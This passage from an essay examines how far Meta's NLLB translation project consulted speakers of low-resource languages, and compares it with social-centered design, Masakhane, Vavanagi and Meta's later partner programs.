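Wang, Cooper and Eby (2023) make the argument at length in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, which discusses ChatGPT but not NLLB. They criticize AI companies for usually taking "human-centered" to mean that a product should work well and safely for the individual user. OpenAI, for example, collected people's ratings of ChatGPT's answers and asked experts to provoke bad ones. Such tests can improve the answers, but they can't show what happens to schools or offices when millions of people start using the product.

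Wang and colleagues discuss three cases. ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact reported the bribery. Universities responded to a new way of cheating with detectors that often wrongly flag the work of students who aren't native English speakers. Samsung engineers put confidential company information into the chatbot. In each case, people and organisations with more money or know-how could cope better. For instance, a mayor can hire lawyers, but a job applicant may never learn that an employer has read something false about them.

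A social-centered project would study organisations and societies as well as users, include people who never use the product, and follow the effects for years. It would involve social scientists and affected communities early enough for them to challenge the plan. It would also release the system first to small groups that it was likely to affect heavily. Wang and colleagues accept that all this would slow AI development.

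The NLLB interviews meet part of this standard. Speakers talked about schools, jobs, local media and older relatives, and a sociologist helped design the study. But the team interviewed individuals, apparently once each and before there was a model to try, so it couldn't observe how translation affected any community. Wang and colleagues also criticise the assumption that what one user says holds for the groups that user belongs to. The same criticism applies to the NLLB study, which had only one speaker for most of its languages.

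In two papers, Wang and colleagues also drew different conclusions from the same research on attitudes to AI in India. In 2022, the NLLB team used it to defend interviewing mostly immigrants. Wang and colleagues later cited it as a reason to develop ways of hearing a range of views within communities. The later conclusion is better because it doesn't leave out people who did not emigrate.

"Human-centered" and "social-centered" approaches differ less than the labels suggest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Value Sensitive Design already takes non-users into account. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) also uses "human-centered" for an approach that considers readers of translated texts, institutions and whole language communities. Wang objects mainly to how AI companies practise human-centered design.

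Wang has also defended the NLLB team's way of working. In the McGill Reporter, Wang said that the team was "very conscious about not wanting to be overbearing" and that the work should avoid "a new form of digital colonialism". Wang also said that universities have to work with big technology companies because the work takes immense resources. NLLB's own figures, which add up to about 650,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, support this. That explains why Meta had to supply the computers, but speakers could still, at least in principle, set the goals of a project that runs on a company's machines.

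### What the speakers could decide

Wang and colleagues admit that even under their proposal, researchers would choose which communities to involve and on what terms. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), whom they cite on this problem, sort participation into four modes in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. Developers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussions of ready-made options, collaborate with them on designs, or let them own the process, which means deciding both what to build and how to make the decisions. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.

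A review of 80 papers on participatory AI projects found mostly consultation. In 68 projects, researchers asked about people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, and in 57 of those they did so only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Only eight projects involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose, and none let participants rule out AI.

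Delgado and colleagues wrote about AI projects in general, but the NLLB interviews clearly count as consultation. Meta's researchers set the goal of doubling language coverage, chose whom to interview and made the decisions afterwards. Speakers could presumably decline an interview, but neither they nor their communities could veto a language's inclusion. Meta presumably kept the transcripts, and it also licenses the model. The team did not report whether it paid the speakers.

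One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that when time and money run short, a team talks "to a bunch of people" and "we call it 'human-centered design'". That is a little harsh for NLLB, because its interviewers asked broad questions, while most of the 80 projects asked only about parts of the user interface. The answers could therefore affect more, and they probably influenced the choice of translation directions for human rating.

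Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026), in *Vavanagi*, offer a similar scale for language projects, based on who started the project, who designed it, who runs it day to day and who controls the data. They define five levels, from the first, where outsiders consult a community but do the work themselves, to the fifth, where the community fills all four roles. They don't rate NLLB, but its interviews belong at the first level. The project as a whole is closer to the second, where speakers also supply data or feedback, because native speakers suggested languages and translators produced the test sentences.

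### Speakers who do the research themselves

In Masakhane, a network for research on African languages, speakers take part as researchers, which is much closer to ownership than to consultation. The network began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference. According to *Masakhane* (2020), it aimed to build a community of researchers as well as datasets and tools. The paper lists its authors in random order, after a symbol that stands for the whole community. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) has more than 40 authors, whose affiliations include Google Research, South Africa's parliament and a dental college in Enugu, Nigeria. Olewale and colleagues credit Masakhane with translation datasets and benchmarks for more than 30 African languages.

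Such work can also produce good translations. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared NLLB-200 with models from a 2022 paper on African news translation, which Masakhane researchers wrote with others, including NLLB's leader, Angela Fan. The earlier models had higher BLEU scores in 12 of 26 translation directions and NLLB-200 in 13, with one tie. The earlier models scored 24.7 to NLLB-200's 7.7 from French into Bambara, but 15.7 to its 25.8 from English into Luganda. The test suited the earlier models because their developers had adapted them to news with a few thousand translations. Those developers had also started from large models that others had already trained, so the result doesn't show that communities can do without big companies.

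Masakhane's members aren't typical speakers either. As researchers, they presumably have more education and better internet access than most people who speak Luo or Bambara, which was also true of many NLLB interviewees. But Masakhane's members can change what their projects do.

Vavanagi is a project for a single language, Hula, which has about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. After members of a WhatsApp group discussed whether AI could speed up Bible translation, one member with a technical background used AI coding tools to build a website for collecting translations. The group's administrators check the translations. Hula speakers in towns, who may use the language less but have more money, pay into a prize fund that gives village translators 0.10 kina (about two US cents) per sentence. The first 2,000 sentences took two weeks, and the next 1,500 took three days. In all, 77 translators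 have produced more than 12,000 sentence pairs, and the technology has cost less than $20.

Olewale and colleagues put their own project, Vavanagi, at the top of their scale, and the facts support this. But Vavanagi has so far produced data and no translation model. It also depended on an organised group that already wanted the work done, and Meta could hardly have arranged that in 200 languages.

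### Criticism of participation and of the low-resource label

Most of the relevant criticism is about participation or language technology in general. Delgado and colleagues draw on Sloane and colleagues, who distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They also cite Birhane and colleagues, who distinguish participation meant to improve an algorithm or process from participation meant to explore a problem collectively. Critics in this tradition object that developers often extract people's input for goals those people did not set. Some call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only rate or choose between options developers have already drawn up. Developers can use this to make a finished decision look legitimate.

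The NLLB interviews were more open than that, since speakers could raise whatever they liked. But the team had already chosen to work on machine translation, and had perhaps made many other decisions too.

Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, is more concerned with who benefits. In an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), she linked the sudden interest in linguistic diversity to companies looking for new markets, and asked whether the people supplying the data are the ones building the technology. She also said that if a community doesn't want its language digitised, developers have to accept that. She admitted that she has no answer when a community is divided, as when young people want to record their language and their elders object. She didn't mention NLLB, but such disputes show why one interviewee can't consent for everyone who speaks a language.

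Communities can also refuse part of a project. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) describe a speech project for Kanien'kéha, also known as Mohawk. Community members told the researchers that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had died. The researchers left those voices out, and their 24 hours of recordings fell to 3.46 usable hours. The NLLB interviewees had no comparable say over training data. Nigatu and colleagues warn that efforts to include more languages can lead to exploitative data collection, though they mention NLLB only as an example of wider language coverage.

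Steven Bird, a linguist who works with an Aboriginal community in northern Australia, objects to the term "low-resource language". In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), he argues that it reduces complicated social and political situations to missing data and casts technologists as rescuers. Many small languages are mainly oral, and their speakers use another language, such as a creole or a regional form of English, to deal with outsiders. Bird thinks better technology for those contact languages may be more useful than translation into every local one.

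Bird gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Australian authorities told Aboriginal people living in overcrowded housing to stand apart from each other. This advice was easy to translate but hard to follow. Bird suggests that telling people to stay in their family groups would have suited them better, and local elders wanted to work out the message with the authorities. Interviewers who ask about translation will tend to hear about problems that translation can solve. An NLLB interviewee had also talked about health advice in the pandemic, but the concern was getting timely translations.

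Bird's paper came out shortly before NLLB, and his criticism applies only partly to the project. He supports extending language technology to languages with a realistic prospect of a written standard, and the NLLB team dropped many languages that lacked one. Igbo is too widely spoken to be what Bird means by a local language. His argument is a more serious challenge to projects that aim to cover 1,600 languages.

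William Lamb, a professor of Gaelic ethnology and linguistics at the University of Edinburgh, did comment on NLLB itself, saying in an article on the news platform Nordot that Meta should talk to native Gaelic speakers if it wants to improve its translations. Meta's interviewees may have included a Gaelic speaker, but a general conversation about hopes and fears would not reveal which Gaelic sentences the model gets wrong. Speakers would have to keep checking the model's output to find those errors.

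### The case for consultation

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers from the projects they had reviewed, and several defended limited participation. One said that full participation would require people to come to the office and make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, and they seem to be right, since Vavanagi's translators don't have to make every decision for the community to be in charge. The same researcher admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing.

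A better defence is that interviews are feasible across many languages. A community project in each of the 36 languages would have taken far longer than the NLLB interviews and needed local people willing to run it. Interviews can also reveal problems that engineers would miss. Carpuat and colleagues cite interview studies with migrant workers in India and immigrants in the United States. These studies found that translation apps did not support communication well enough and that this seriously affected people's daily lives, which test scores alone would not have shown.

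Consultation may make a company feel less need to share control, because it can call its project human-centered after a few dozen interviews. Meta's later projects give some evidence on whether this happened.

### What speakers could do in Meta's later projects

In 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues mentioned long-term interviews and fieldwork, which were close to what Wang later recommended, but no results from them seem to have appeared. Meta's later interviews about speech translation were with speakers of Mandarin and Spanish, which are not low-resource languages.

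The Open Language Data Initiative gives speakers a larger role. According to McGill Reporter, it grew out of the NLLB team's community-centered approach. Contributors can translate more than 6,000 sentences from English Wikipedia into their languages to help train and test translation models. The initiative also maintains FLORES+, the community-governed successor to FLORES-200, according to *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026).

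Outside teams have extended the test set to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, and to four minority languages of Nigeria. The 2026 paper adds Sena and the Mozambican varieties of two languages already in the set. Researchers who speak a neglected variety, or work with its speakers, can now add it without waiting for Meta. This is much fuller participation than an interview, and it partly answers the Moroccan Arabic speaker's concern. Contributors still mostly translate sentences that someone else chose, though the Emakhuwa team worked from Portuguese instead of English.

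In February 2025, Meta invited outside partners to help improve translation and speech technology, in support of UNESCO's work on underserved languages. Meta's *Announcing the Language Technology Partner Program* (2025) presented this as a way to bring speakers of these languages "into the digital conversation". In practice, Meta mainly wanted data. Amonimo's *Meta and UNESCO Unveils Language Technology Partner Program to Advance AI Translation* (2025) reports that Meta asked for at least ten hours of speech. Digital Watch's *Meta partners with UNESCO to improve AI language technology* reports that Meta also asked for transcriptions and translated texts, and would release the finished models openly.

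The government of Nunavut in Canada was an early partner and contributed recordings of Inuktut, the language of the Inuit there. A government can negotiate with Meta in a way that a single interviewee can't. Nunavut's interest also fits a remark by the Canadian researcher Kuhn, quoted by Bird, that no Indigenous community his team had spoken with, apart from the Inuit, had shown much interest in machine translation.

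Partners contributed more than interviewees, because Meta used their data in a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. In return, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), they could attend technical workshops where Meta's researchers taught them to build language tools with open models. But Meta designed the system and decided what data it needed, so the partners' participation is still at the second level of Olewale and colleagues' scale, unless their agreements gave them more control than the public descriptions suggest.

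Meta's 2026 translation system may also help communities by being easier to run and adapt. Alastruey and colleagues report that their models, with one to eight billion parameters, match or beat a general language model with 70 billion, so they need much less computing power. One version can also look up relevant translations as it works, which lets it adapt without retraining. If the Hula group could obtain such a model, the group might be able to run it on modest hardware and give it the sentences its members have collected.

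The group would then control how it used the model, but Meta would still have designed it. Adelani and Maltais (2026) argue in *making invisible languages exist* that communities should be able to design the technology around their own needs, as well as choose what to do with it.
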